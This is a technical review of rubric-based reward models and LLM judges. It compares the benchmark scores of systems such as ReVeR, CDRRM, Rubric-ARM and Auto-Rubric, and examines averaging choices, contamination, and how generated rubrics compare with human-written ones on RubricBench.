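*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) gives a broad comparison of reward models and introduces ReVeR, which has a rubric generator and a judge, each with 4 billion parameters. The generator reasons about the prompt without seeing any answers, then writes hard rules and principles. The judge scores one answer at a time and can run short Python programs to check mechanical requirements, such as a word limit.

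Each hard rule earns 0 or 1, and each principle earns a whole number from 0 to 100. If h is the number of hard rules that an answer satisfies and $\bar{p}$ is its average score on the principles, the total is

$$
S = h + \frac{\bar{p}}{101}
$$

Suppose the rubric for the autumn-leaves prompt has two hard rules, the word limit and the right cause, and one principle about helpful detail. The 40-word answer breaks the limit but scores 95 for detail, so its total is 1 + 95/101 = 1.94. The 22-word answer satisfies both rules and scores 60 for detail, so its total is 2.59. Principles cannot add a full point, so they affect the ranking only among answers that satisfy the same number of hard rules. But the hard rules all count equally, so an answer that breaks an important rule and satisfies two trivial ones can beat an answer that satisfies only the important one.

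The teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, generated a rubric for each of 41,388 preference pairs and judged the two answers separately, without access to the label. Liu and Wang kept the 30,310 pairs on which its scores agreed with the label. They then trained the generator further with reinforcement learning on another 7,118 pairs. In total, ReVeR used about 48,500 labelled pairs as well as the teacher's text.

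Liu and Wang tested it on eleven parts of existing benchmarks, four of which measure instruction following. The last two columns below are averages calculated from their results.

| Reward model | Parameters | All 11 tests | Four instruction-following tests | Other seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM, trained to reason before its verdict | 32B | 65.8% | 50.4% | 74.7% |
| RM-R1, version without rubric instructions | 32B | 65.6% | 51.7% | 73.5% |
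| Rubric-ARM | Two 8B models | 66.3% | 57.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, untrained, following ReVeR's procedure | 4B | 57.0% | 53.0% | 59.2% |
| ReVeR | Two 4B models | 69.1% | 69.1% | 69.2% |

ReVeR's overall lead comes entirely from instruction following. On the other seven tests, it trails all three trained competitors, though two of them are much larger.

Running code probably explains part of that lead. On pairs from IFEval, untrained Qwen3.5-4B with the Python tool scored 70.7%, almost the same as the fully trained Rubric-ARM (70.8%). In one example, a user asks for the letter p to appear at least 15 times. ReVeR and Rubric-ARM wrote nearly the same rule. ReVeR's program counted 16 in one answer and 13 in the other, and its judge correctly chose the answer with 16. Rubric-ARM's judge, which had to count by reading, chose the answer with 13 every time.

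ReVeR is much less reliable when no hard rule separates the answers, which happens on 41–42% of test pairs. On these pairs, the average score for principles favours the correct answer only 58–59% of the time.

### RewardBench and RM-Bench

The tables below combine results from several papers. "Votes" is the number of judgements combined for each verdict; scalar models don't use votes. A dash means no figure is given here.

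**RewardBench**

| Reward model | Kind | Parameters | Votes | Chat | Chat Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama version | Scalar | 8B | – | – | – | 97.8% |
| INF-ORM | Scalar | 70B | – | 96.6% | 91.0% | 95.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 version | Scalar | 8B | – | – | – | 93.7% |
| Skywork-Critic | Generative | 70B | Not stated | 96.6% | 87.9% | 93.3% |
| Branch-and-rethink | Generative | 8B | Not stated | 95.8% | 80.1% | 91.0% |
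| RRM | Generative | 32B | 1 | 94.7% | 81.1% | – |
| RM-R1, rubric version | Rubric | 32B | 1 | 95.3% | 83.1% | 91.4% |
| DeepSeek-GRM | Rubric | 27B | 1 | 94.1% | 78.3% | 86.0% |
| CDRRM, trained judge | Rubric | Two 14B models | Not stated | 95.8% | 90.9% | 92.8% |
| CDRRM, untrained judge | Rubric | Two 8B models | Not stated | 93.9% | 86.5% | 90.4% |
| Rubric-ARM | Rubric | Two 8B models | 1 | 89.4% | 79.6% | – |
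| ReVeR | Rubric | Two 4B models | 1 | 85.4% | 74.3% | – |
| Auto-Rubric with Qwen3-8B | Rubric | 8B | 5 | – | – | 93.5% |

The 32-billion-parameter reasoning models lead on RewardBench in Liu and Wang's comparison, but it includes neither scalar models nor CDRRM. INF-ORM and the larger CDRRM system both score about 91% on Chat Hard, well above any reasoning model Liu and Wang tested.

Even the RM-R1 figures are uncertain. Liu, Yang and colleagues, who built CDRRM, report 83.1% on Chat Hard for the rubric version of RM-R1. Liu and Wang report 80.3% for that version and 83.1% for the one without rubric instructions, so one of the papers may have swapped the labels.

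RewardBench is also close to saturated. On the 358 pairs in its Chat section, RM-R1 scores 95.3% and RRM scores 94.7%, a difference of two pairs. With so few errors left, a better reward model can score only slightly higher, and a few wrong labels could change the ranking.

Overall RewardBench scores don't always use the benchmark's original formula. *RewardBench* (2024) averages five sections, giving half weight to Prior Sets, a section of older datasets. CDRRM's overall scores are plain averages of the other four sections. For one early model in the original ranking, the original formula gives 85.7% and the four-section average gives 87.1%.

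**RM-Bench**

| Reward model | Kind | Parameters | Votes | Chat | Hard pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama version | Scalar | 8B | – | – | – | 96.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 version | Scalar | 8B | – | – | – | 82.6% |
| INF-ORM | Scalar | 70B | – | – | 44.8% | 70.9% |
| Branch-and-rethink | Generative | 8B | Not stated | – | 76.1% | 85.0% |
| RRM | Generative | 32B | 1 | 73.9% | – | – |
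| Qwen3-32B, no rubric | Generative, untrained | 32B | 1 | 70.4% | 77.7% | 85.7% |
| RM-R1, rubric version | Rubric | 32B | 1 | 75.3% | 70.4% | 79.1% |
| DeepSeek-GRM | Rubric | 27B | Not stated | – | 57.0% | 72.7% |
| CDRRM, trained judge | Rubric | Two 14B models | Not stated | – | 83.4% | 87.6% |
| CDRRM, untrained judge | Rubric | Two 8B models | Not stated | – | 81.1% | 86.1% |
| Rubric-ARM | Rubric | Two 8B models | 1 | 69.2% | – | – |
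| ReVeR | Rubric | Two 4B models | 1 | 65.4% | – | – |
| Auto-Rubric with Qwen3-32B | Rubric | 32B | 1 | 77.0% | 82.4% | 88.1% |

The models differ most on hard pairs, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. INF-ORM scores 91.8% on easy pairs but only 44.8% on hard ones. CDRRM's 8-billion-parameter system scores 90.4% on easy pairs and 81.1% on hard ones. Liu, Yang and colleagues present this as evidence that explicit criteria protect against bias towards long or heavily formatted answers.

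The evidence is weaker than it appears in their table, which leaves out Skywork-Reward-V2. If that model's 96.0% is the usual average of easy, normal and hard accuracy, it must score at least 88% on hard pairs, because even perfect scores on the other two would require that much. A scalar model can therefore resist the bias too. Qwen3-32B also reaches 77.7% without a rubric, so much of the resistance may come from a strong model reasoning through the answers.

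### RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench

**RewardBench 2**

| Reward model | Kind | Parameters | Votes | Precise instruction following | Focus | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama version | Scalar | 8B | – | – | – | 86.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 version | Scalar | 8B | – | – | – | 78.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | Generative | Undisclosed | Not stated | 57.5% | 84.1% | – |
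| RRM | Generative | 32B | 1 | 34.4% | 83.6% | – |
| Qwen3-32B, no rubric | Generative, untrained | 32B | 10 | 46.9% | 92.9% | 75.6% |
| RM-R1, rubric version | Rubric | 32B | 1 | 33.1% | 84.2% | – |
| Rubric-ARM | Rubric | Two 8B models | 1 | 41.9% | 89.4% | – |
| Rubric-ARM | Rubric | Two 8B models | 5 | 46.2% | 90.3% | – |
| ReVeR | Rubric | Two 4B models | 1 | 55.0% | 69.6% | – |
| ReVeR | Rubric | Two 4B models | 5 | 59.4% | 75.4% | – |
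| Auto-Rubric with Qwen3-32B | Rubric | 32B | 10 | 52.5% | 93.1% | 82.3% |

Rubric-ARM leads on Focus among the models that Liu and Wang compare. But Qwen3-32B scores higher with ten votes and no rubric, so the lead doesn't show that rubrics are especially helpful for that task. Reinforcement learning lowered ReVeR's accuracy on Focus from 75.3% to 69.6%, while its accuracy on precise instruction following rose by 3.5 points.

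Some pairwise judges do worse than the 25% chance level on precise instruction following. Xu and colleagues, who built Rubric-ARM, report 20.6% for a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 and 9.4% for JudgeLRM. The test procedure may explain these low scores. If a judge has to prefer the good answer in three separate comparisons, random guessing succeeds only one time in eight. *Open Rubric System* (2026) describes a stricter version, in which the judge sees each pair in both orders. A pointwise model like ReVeR only has to give the good answer the highest of four scores, so part of its advantage may come from an easier test.

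**JudgeBench**

| Reward model | Kind | Parameters | Votes | Knowledge | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama version | Scalar | 8B | – | – | – | 83.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 version | Scalar | 8B | – | – | – | 73.4% |
| RRM | Generative | 32B | 1 | 69.5% | 79.9% | – |
| RM-R1, no rubric instructions | Generative | 32B | 1 | 66.6% | 75.8% | – |
| Qwen3-32B, no rubric | Generative, untrained | 32B | 5 | – | – | 75.7% |
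| RM-R1, rubric version | Rubric | 32B | 1 | 64.0% | 65.1% | – |
| Rubric-ARM | Rubric | Two 8B models | 1 | 60.9% | 62.4% | – |
| ReVeR | Rubric | Two 4B models | 1 | 64.4% | 72.9% | – |
| ReVeR | Rubric | Two 4B models | 5 | 69.2% | 83.9% | – |
| Auto-Rubric with Qwen3-32B | Rubric | 32B | 5 | – | – | 80.9% |

On JudgeBench, where the task is mostly to find the correct answer, the 32-billion-parameter reasoning models have the highest scores among those based on a single judgement. RM-R1 scores higher without the rubric instructions, by 10.7 points on reasoning, though the two versions start from different base models.

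### Qwen3-8B without a rubric

Measuring what a rubric adds requires the same judge's score without one. Two papers report very different scores for Qwen3-8B.

| Judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B without a rubric, in CDRRM's tests | 79.7% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-8B with CDRRM's rubrics | 90.4% | 86.1% |
| Qwen3-8B without a rubric, in Auto-Rubric's tests | 92.93% | 86.90% |

CDRRM's rubrics raise the judge's score more than ten points above its own baseline, but that score is still below Auto-Rubric's baseline on both benchmarks.

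In the Auto-Rubric paper, *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned on Qwen3's thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before it answers. They combined five votes on RewardBench. On RM-Bench they used a single judgement, so voting can't explain the 12-point difference there.

CDRRM's appendix lists training settings but not the number of votes or the sampling temperature. The only clue to how the judge was run is its prompt, which ends with "/no_think", the command that turns off Qwen3's thinking mode. It's unclear whether the judge without a rubric received the same command. If it did, CDRRM's rubrics may be compensating for reasoning that the judge could have done itself. Auto-Rubric's rubric, tested with thinking on, added only 0.6 points on RewardBench and 1.4 on RM-Bench, but it is a different rubric, and its generator was never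 given the test answers. Running CDRRM's judge in thinking mode, with and without its rubrics, would show whether the rubrics still help when the judge can reason.

Different averaging methods may explain some of the gap on RM-Bench. The benchmark has 129 chat prompts, 441 on safety, 529 on mathematics and 228 on code. Xie and colleagues report 85.67% overall for Qwen3-32B without a rubric, but a plain average of its four domain scores can't exceed 82.3%, even with the higher of its two reported safety scores, so their total must give more weight to the larger domains. If the same weighting applies to Qwen3-8B and CDRRM's total weights the domains equally, Auto-Rubric's 86.90% is several points too high for this comparison, and CDRRM's system might score higher. The two baselines would probably still be far apart.

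Xu and colleagues report a third, still lower result for untrained Qwen3-8B. When the model wrote its own rubrics, it scored 73.9% on RewardBench's Chat section and 63.6% on Chat Hard. Even with perfect scores on the other two main sections, its overall score would be below 92.93%. The same model's scores can therefore range from poor to excellent depending on how a team prompts and runs it.

### Averaging on RewardBench 2

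The RewardBench 2 totals that Xie and colleagues report match an average over all prompts rather than the official average over the six domains, which Malik and colleagues specify. Calculating how this affects the totals requires the number of prompts in each domain.

Yue and colleagues count 1,865 prompts, or 1,763 without Ties, which leaves 102 for Ties. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) lists sizes for the other five domains that add up to only 1,753. It lists 159 prompts for precise instruction following, but Auto-Rubric's percentages for that domain correspond exactly to 75 and 84 prompts out of 160. If that domain has 160 prompts, safety must have 450, not the 441 listed, for the total to reach 1,763. The table uses these reconstructed sizes with Auto-Rubric's results for Qwen3-32B.

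| Domain | Prompts | No rubric | With rubric | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 65.68% | 74.53% | 8.85 |
| Focus | 495 | 92.93% | 93.13% | 0.20 |
| Mathematics | 183 | 85.79% | 86.34% | 0.55 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | 46.88% | 52.50% | 5.62 |
| Safety | 450 | 77.13% | 87.47% | 10.34 |
| Ties | 102 | 56.86% | 82.35% | 25.49 |
| Average over prompts | 1,865 | 75.6% | 82.3% | 6.7 |
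| Average over domains | | 70.9% | 79.4% | 8.5 |

Weighting each domain by its number of prompts raises both scores because Focus, the easiest domain, is also the largest. It reduces the apparent gain from the rubric. Under this weighting, safety and factuality account for about 70% of the improvement. In the official average, Ties alone accounts for half of it, with only 102 prompts.

Malik and colleagues score Ties partly on the size of the gaps between scores. Auto-Rubric's two results for Ties correspond to exactly 58 and 84 of the 102 prompts, which suggests that Xie and colleagues only counted prompts as right or wrong. If so, even the 79.4% in the last row isn't an official score.

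This weakens Auto-Rubric's best-known comparison, in which Qwen3-8B with the learned rubric scored 80.91% and the Qwen3 version of Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 78.20%. Xie and colleagues took the Skywork score from published results. If that score uses the official average, the two are not directly comparable. Switching to the official average lowers Qwen3-32B's score with the rubric by 2.9 points. A similar drop for Qwen3-8B would leave it at about 78.0%, level with the Skywork model, but this is a rough estimate without Qwen3-8B's domain scores.

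Other papers use only part of the benchmark. Yue and colleagues exclude Ties and set aside 100 cases from each remaining domain to develop their method, so they test on 1,263 cases. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* also excludes Ties. Leaving out Ties, the domain with the largest gain, could make a rubric look less useful than it does in Auto-Rubric's results.

On RM-Bench, the rubric helped most on hard chat pairs, where it raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 36.95% to 50.90%. The gain was 4.7 points across all hard pairs and 2.4 points across the whole benchmark. An accuracy of 50.90% is still about the level of random guessing, so the rubric removed most of a harmful preference for elaborate answers but did not make the judge good at these pairs.

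### Percentages and percentage points

The papers' headline gains are also hard to compare because some are in percentage points and others are relative to the competitor's score.

| Comparison | Scores | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric-RM (OpenRubrics) against the 7B RM-R1 | 70.1% and 61.7% | 8.4 | 13.6% |
| Rubric-ARM against Rubric-RM | 74.8% and 70.1% | 4.7 | 6.7% |
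| CDRRM against the 32B RM-R1, three benchmarks | 88.3% and 83.5% | 4.8 | 5.7% |
| CDRRM against the 32B RM-R1, hard pairs in RM-Bench | 83.4% and 70.4% | 13.0 | 18.5% |

Xu and colleagues report Rubric-ARM's gain as "+4.7%", meaning percentage points, while Liu, Yang and colleagues claim relative gains of 5.7% and 18% for CDRRM. CDRRM's 5.7% gain in average accuracy therefore looks one point larger than Rubric-ARM's, but the two are almost equal when measured the same way.

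The choice of competitor also affects these figures. The 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 is a natural comparison for Rubric-RM because it is the strongest reward model of similar size in Xu and colleagues' table, but Rubric-RM has two 8-billion-parameter models and a newer base, Qwen3 instead of Qwen2.5. Rubric-ARM leads the best 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 in the same table, which scored 74.0%, by only 0.8 points. On hard pairs in RM-Bench, R3's 8-billion-parameter model scored 71.9%, so CDRRM leads the best earlier rubric system by 11.5 points, not 13.0.

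CDRRM's average also depends on its RMB scores:

| Reward model | Kind | Parameters | Votes | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM | Scalar | 70B | – | 78.3% |
| Branch-and-rethink | Generative | 8B | Not stated | 79.6% |
| DeepSeek-GRM | Rubric | 27B | Not stated | 78.3% |
| RM-R1, rubric version | Rubric | 32B | Not stated | 80.0% |
| CDRRM, untrained judge | Rubric | Two 8B models | Not stated | 80.8% |
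| CDRRM, trained judge | Rubric | Two 14B models | Not stated | 84.4% |

DeepSeek's paper reports 69.0% for a single DeepSeek-GRM judgement on RMB, 9.3 points below the score in this table. RMB includes pairs and larger sets of answers, so the two papers may have used different parts of it. Their scores shouldn't be ranked against each other.

### The cost of extra judgements

Voting alone can change a score as much as a new training method does. Combining five judgements raised Rubric-RM's average over ten tests by 2.9 points and Rubric-ARM's by 1.4. In Liu and Wang's comparison, ReVeR gained 4.7 points from voting. Before reinforcement learning, it gained 5.4 points overall and 15.6 on JudgeBench's reasoning pairs. ReVeR may benefit so much because it counts tied scores as errors, and averaging several scores breaks many ties.

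Those votes require a lot of generated text. The median text from ReVeR's teacher was about 2,000 tokens for a rubric and its reasoning, and 3,100 for judging one answer. If ReVeR's outputs are as long, comparing two answers takes about 8,200 tokens with one judgement of each and 33,000 with five. A scalar model generates no text, and the best 8-billion-parameter scalar model still has the highest overall score in the RewardBench, RM-Bench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench tables.

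Pointwise scoring can save some compute. On RM-Bench, a pointwise judge needs only six judgements per prompt, one for each version of an answer. *Open Rubric System* uses 18, because its pairwise judge compares all nine combinations in both orders.

Rubrics can also take less time than other written reasoning. Rubric-ARM finished the speed test in 33.5 seconds, while the 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 took 260 seconds and the 14-billion-parameter version took 323. Five Rubric-ARM judgements run one after another would take about 168 seconds, less than a single judgement from either RM-R1 model. Xu and colleagues took the RM-R1 times from an earlier paper, so differences in hardware or software could affect the comparison, but the gap is large.

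### Test questions in the training data

A reward model may also score well because it, or the model it started from, was trained on the test questions. RewardBench and RM-Bench have been public since 2024, before Qwen3 was released, and RewardBench reuses prompts from older datasets. Most of RewardBench 2's prompts had not been published before its release, which reduces the risk for models trained before mid-2025 but not for later ones.

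Liu and Wang found no overlap between the IFEval-like prompts in ReVeR's training data and the IFEval and IFBench prompts in its tests. But those training prompts account for only 1,570 of the 30,310 pairs ReVeR was trained to imitate, and the check doesn't cover any data used to train Qwen3.5-4B before Liu and Wang's own training.

Comparing the same model with and without a rubric partly controls for memorised benchmark answers, since they are available both times. But a rubric might help the model use what it has memorised. If the model already knows the benchmark well, the comparison could also hide a real benefit, because there would be few errors for the rubric to correct.

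## Generated rubrics compared with human-written ones

Benchmark scores for finished systems don't separate errors in the rubric from errors by the judge that applied it. One way to separate them is to give the same judge a human-written rubric, as *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did for 1,147 difficult pairs of answers.

### The design of RubricBench

The pairs and their preference labels come from existing datasets, including HelpSteer3, PPE and RewardBench 2. Zhang and colleagues kept a pair only if it was hard in at least one of these ways:

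- The prompt makes several demands, some of them unstated. For example, an explanation of blockchain for grandparents should avoid jargon.
- The worse answer looks better, because it is at least 1.5 times as long, has more elaborate formatting or sounds more confident.
- Judge models made at least two kinds of reasoning error when they assessed the answers.

Nine annotators, a mix of practitioners and doctoral students, wrote the rubrics from the prompts without seeing the answers. Two worked independently on each prompt, and a senior reviewer merged their versions, keeping only the criteria both annotators agreed on. Each rubric has two to ten yes-or-no questions, usually four to six. General chat makes up 37% of the pairs, and coding and STEM questions make up about 24% each. The rest test instruction following and safety.

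### A gap of about 27 points

Each judge compared the answers without a rubric, with a rubric it had written from the prompt, and with the human rubric.

| Judge | Human rubric | Own rubric | Gap between the rubrics, in points | No rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 85.3% | 58.0% | 27.3 | 56.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 84.9% | 57.8% | 27.1 | 38.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.7% | 56.4% | 28.3 | 52.0% |
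| Qwen3.5-Plus | 84.2% | 59.3% | 24.9 | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 82.9% | 54.6% | 28.3 | 51.5% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 82.5% | 60.4% | 22.1 | 57.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.4% | 46.7% | 26.7 | 40.2% |

Zhang and colleagues report a gap of 27 points, which is a fair summary. The seven gaps average 26.4 points. (They print 27.3 for GPT-OSS-120B, but their own accuracies give 28.3.)

Two of the judges score well below the 50% chance level without a rubric, which makes sense given how the team chose the pairs. If the worse answer usually looks better, a judge that relies on appearance will be wrong more than half the time. The selection probably also widens the 27-point gap, because the team filtered for pairs on which models reason badly but not for pairs on which human rubrics fail. The gap on ordinary prompts could be much smaller.

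The benefit of a judge's own rubric is less certain than that of a human one. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same benchmark in *Support Vector Rubrics*, and GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 56.1% without a rubric to 51.8% with its own. Their five judges averaged 57.4% without a rubric and 57.3% with their own. With human rubrics, GPT-OSS-120B scored similarly in both papers, at 84.7% and 83.1%.

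Training a rubric generator in advance doesn't necessarily help either. In Sun and colleagues' tests, GPT-OSS-120B scored 52.0% with rubrics from Rubric-ARM's trained generator and 55.2% without rubrics.

Zhang and colleagues also had two people judge a random sample of 100 pairs. They were right 92% of the time with human rubrics but only 61% with rubrics from Gemini. On the same pairs, Gemini was right 83% of the time with human rubrics and 54% with its own. Replacing the human rubrics with Gemini's lowered accuracy by about 30 points for both the people and Gemini, while replacing the people with Gemini lowered it by 7 to 9. On these pairs, writing the rubric was evidently a much bigger problem than applying it. But nobody judged the sample without a rubric, so the experiment can't show whether Gemini's criteria misled the people or whether they would have done just as badly without them.

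Generating more rubrics didn't close the gap. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32, and rounds of revision made its rubrics slightly worse. Gemini-3-Flash scored 75.4% with two criteria picked at random from each human rubric, but only 58.0% with a complete rubric of its own.

A judge can still reach a bad verdict with a good rubric. In one case, a human-written rubric required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge noted that one answer failed this requirement, then chose it anyway because it explained the problem better.

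### What generated rubrics leave out and what they add

Zhang and colleagues had a model match generated criteria to human-written ones. Five prompting methods recovered 26% to 54% of the human criteria. Of the generated criteria, 54% to 76% matched nothing in the human rubric, and the team calls these "hallucinated".

"Hallucinated" is too strong a word for any generated criterion that the human rubric lacks. If a generated rubric has 15 criteria and includes all five from the human rubric, the other ten count as hallucinated, however sensible they are. *Rubricon* (2026) describes a comparison that doesn't depend on wording, in which a judge scores the same responses with generated and expert rubrics and the researchers check whether the two sets of scores rank the responses similarly. The missing human criteria are the more serious finding, because a judge that follows its rubric isn't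 instructed to check for what the rubric omits.

RIFT, the Rubric Failure Taxonomy, names such faults. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists nine, drawing on research into educational tests. The examples below apply them to the autumn-leaves prompt.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | "The answer is engaging" |
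| Ungrounded verification | "The science is up to date", with no facts or sources to check against |
| Non-atomic criterion | "Correct, friendly and within 30 words", as a single yes-or-no question |
| Missing criteria | Nothing about the word limit |
| Misaligned criterion | "Recommends places to see autumn colours" |
| Rigid criterion | "Uses the word 'carotenoids'", though "yellow pigments" would do |
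| Redundant criteria | "Brief", "concise" and "no padding", each earning a point |
| Hackable rubric | A point for every scientific term |
| Miscalibrated weights | 50% for detail and 10% for the word limit |

The version of RIFT in *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), a study of medical benchmarks, also includes "low signal", for rubrics that give nearly the same score to answers of clearly different quality. The one-step rubric in CDRRM's JavaScript example had this fault, because both answers satisfied all its rules.

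Yue and colleagues used RIFT to examine failures on RewardBench 2. They sampled 200 wrong verdicts per domain from a Qwen3-8B judge using its own rubrics, and had DeepSeek-V4-Flash classify them. Missing criteria accounted for 34.2%, and misaligned or rigid criteria for 24.1%.

RubricBench contains clear cases of both. One user asks, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", without giving an interest rate. The human rubric requires the answer to identify the missing rate and ask for it. The generated rubric checks only the arithmetic, so the judge rejects an answer that asks for the rate and accepts one that assumes 3%.

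Another user asks for Java code that converts SQL queries to MongoDB "to handle all the cases", which isn't realistic. The human-written rubric rewards an answer that acknowledges this and defines what it will cover. The generated rubric requires a particular library and design pattern that the user never mentioned. Using the generated rubric, the judge prefers code that falsely claims to handle everything.

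Missing criteria reduce accuracy most on safety prompts. For a request to describe a real celebrity's body in fetishistic detail, the generated rubric includes criteria for supplying the details but none for refusing. In Zhang and colleagues' main comparison, Gemini-3-Flash judged only 25% to 29% of RubricBench's safety pairs correctly with generated rubrics, compared with about 90% with human rubrics.

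Yue and colleagues' results follow the same pattern. Rubrics from Rubric-ARM lowered Qwen3-8B's average on RewardBench 2 from 57.0% to 51.6%. Accuracy fell by 28 points on safety and rose by 9 points on precise instruction following. The average over the four domains other than safety hardly changed.

The percentages for each type of failure are less reliable. When Aich and colleagues deliberately damaged expert rubrics and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the fault, it was right 56.7% of the time. It overused the label "misaligned", which was correct only a third of the time, and labelled just 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound. DeepSeek-V4-Flash may make similar errors. Many of the failures may also have been unrelated to the rubric, because Qwen3-8B was wrong on 43% of the prompts without a rubric and 49% with its own.

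Yue and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to generators that never see the answers. RubricBench suggests that this can't be the whole explanation, because its annotators didn't see the answers either and their rubrics still raised most judges above 80%. A generator could have foreseen the missing interest rate from the prompt alone.

### One guide for a whole domain

Yue and colleagues propose a reusable guide for each domain, such as safety or mathematics, instead of a new rubric for every prompt. Their method, Eval-Skill, produces a text called a skill, which combines a procedure for comparing answers with principles for particular situations. With a skill for instruction following, the judge might check explicit limits first and compare the explanations only if both answers comply. A flat list of criteria can't easily express such a condition.

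Eval-Skill writes each skill from 100 labelled cases:

1. The judge assesses the cases. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reads the judgements in batches, along with the correct verdicts, and drafts procedures.
2. Using the drafts as references, DeepSeek-V4-Flash writes five different procedures. The program keeps the two that work best on the 100 cases and merges them to make a third.
3. DeepSeek-V4-Flash adds principles to these procedures. The program tries several merged versions and keeps whichever skill scores best on the 100 cases.

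Eval-Skill learned its skills from 500 labelled RewardBench 2 cases across five domains. On the remaining cases, the skills raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 57.0% to 70.5% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 68.3% to 86.8%. The labelled cases gave the skills an advantage in this comparison, because the rubric generators had none of them. Some of the improvement, including Qwen3-8B's rise from 69.6% to 93.3% on safety, could come from learning the benchmark's conventions, such as when a refusal is the correct response.

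### C2: a judge that can reject its rubric

Kawabata and Sugawara kept the prompt-specific rubrics and trained the judge to ignore bad ones. They first measured how much rubric quality matters. On difficult RM-Bench pairs, they had each base model write five rubrics. GPT-5 then rated each rubric from 1 to 5 on how well it captured the prompt's intent and separated the preferred answer from the rejected one. They tested judges on 300 pairs that had at least one good and one bad rubric.

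| Rubric given to the judge | Judge built on Tulu3-8B-SFT | Judge built on Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Chosen at random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Rated 4 or 5 | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Rated 1 or 2 | 39.6% | 49.3% |

Good and bad rubrics from the same model differed by 19 points for one judge and 25 for the other. Some of that gap comes from the rating method, because GPT-5 rated a rubric partly on whether it favoured the labelled answer. A random rubric made little difference, which fits another of the team's tests, where most self-written rubrics barely changed the judge's confidence in the right answer.

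C2 trains on the most helpful and the most misleading of 16 rubrics written for each pair. Tulu wrote at least one helpful and one misleading rubric for 4,903 of the 5,000 training pairs, and Qwen did so for 4,648. So on nearly every pair, the same model could be right or wrong depending on the rubric it was given.

The generator is trained on these examples with Direct Preference Optimization, which makes the helpful rubric more likely relative to the misleading one. The judge receives a separate reward for distinguishing helpful rubrics from misleading ones.

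Kawabata and Sugawara varied the share of bad rubrics from 10% to 90% to test how well the judge sets them aside. The accuracy of an ordinary Qwen judge fell from 73% to 52%, while C2's fell only from 76% to 70%. With Tulu, the ordinary judge's accuracy fell from 53% to 39% and C2's from 51% to 46%. C2 was slightly less accurate than the ordinary Tulu judge when only 10% of the rubrics were bad, probably because the weaker model also rejected useful rubrics.

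In C2, rejecting bad rubrics helped a little more than writing better ones. Across three benchmarks, replacing C2's judge with an ordinary one lowered scores by 1.8 points with Tulu and 2.3 with Qwen. Replacing its trained rubric generator with the base model lowered them by 1.2 and 1.5 points.

Two of C2's main findings each hold for only one base model. Self-written rubrics lowered average accuracy only for the Tulu judge, and C2 matched rubrics from a model four times larger only with Qwen; with Tulu, it was 12 points behind. C2 also includes no comparison with human rubrics, so it is unclear how much of RubricBench's gap between generated and human rubrics it would close.

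### Support Vector Rubrics

Sun and colleagues argue that models tend to write criteria that describe a good answer in general terms, when the judge needs criteria that separate two similar answers. Their method, also called SVR, builds a bank of about 1,000 criteria from preference pairs and selects a few for each prompt. The name refers to support vector machines, classifiers whose decision boundary depends on the examples closest to it.

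For each criterion, a judge marks both answers as pass or fail and says which is better. The difference in pass marks contributes −1, 0 or 1, and the preference adds or subtracts 0.25. If $z_i$ is the result for criterion i, the margin in favour of answer a over answer b is

$$
F(x,a,b) = \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,w_i\,z_i(x,a,b)
$$

Here $w_i$ is the criterion's general importance and $\alpha_i(x)$ is its relevance to prompt x, which a small network estimates from the prompt's words.

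Of the two leaf answers, only B, the 22-word one, passes "keeps to stated limits", so z for B compared with A is 1.25. Both pass "gives useful detail", but A is better, so z is −0.25. If the combined weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the margin is 0.6 × 1.25 − 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.65, and B wins.

Training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, log(1 + e^−F), over the labelled pairs, where F is the gap in scores. An added penalty discourages the network from choosing near-duplicate criteria. After each round of fitting, the program collects the support pairs, which are those it ranks wrongly or by a margin of at most 0.2.

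GPT-OSS-120B then writes a hard negative for each support pair, an answer that looks plausible but is worse than the preferred one in some important way. For the leaf prompt, this could be a 25-word answer claiming that chlorophyll turns yellow. The program keeps whichever inferior answer comes closest to winning, and the language model proposes new criteria to separate it from the preferred answer. Finally, the program removes criteria that are redundant or rarely useful. The process runs for three rounds.

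With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, SVR scored 82.8% on RubricBench, close to the 83.1% for human rubrics and well above the 59.0% for the judge's own. Safety was the main exception, at 83.8% against 92.5% for human rubrics. The same bank also raised four other judges to between 77% and 82% without retraining. In the ablations, accuracy fell by 3.8 points without the hard negatives and by 9.3 points when the model wrote criteria for good answers in general instead of contrasting the two answers.

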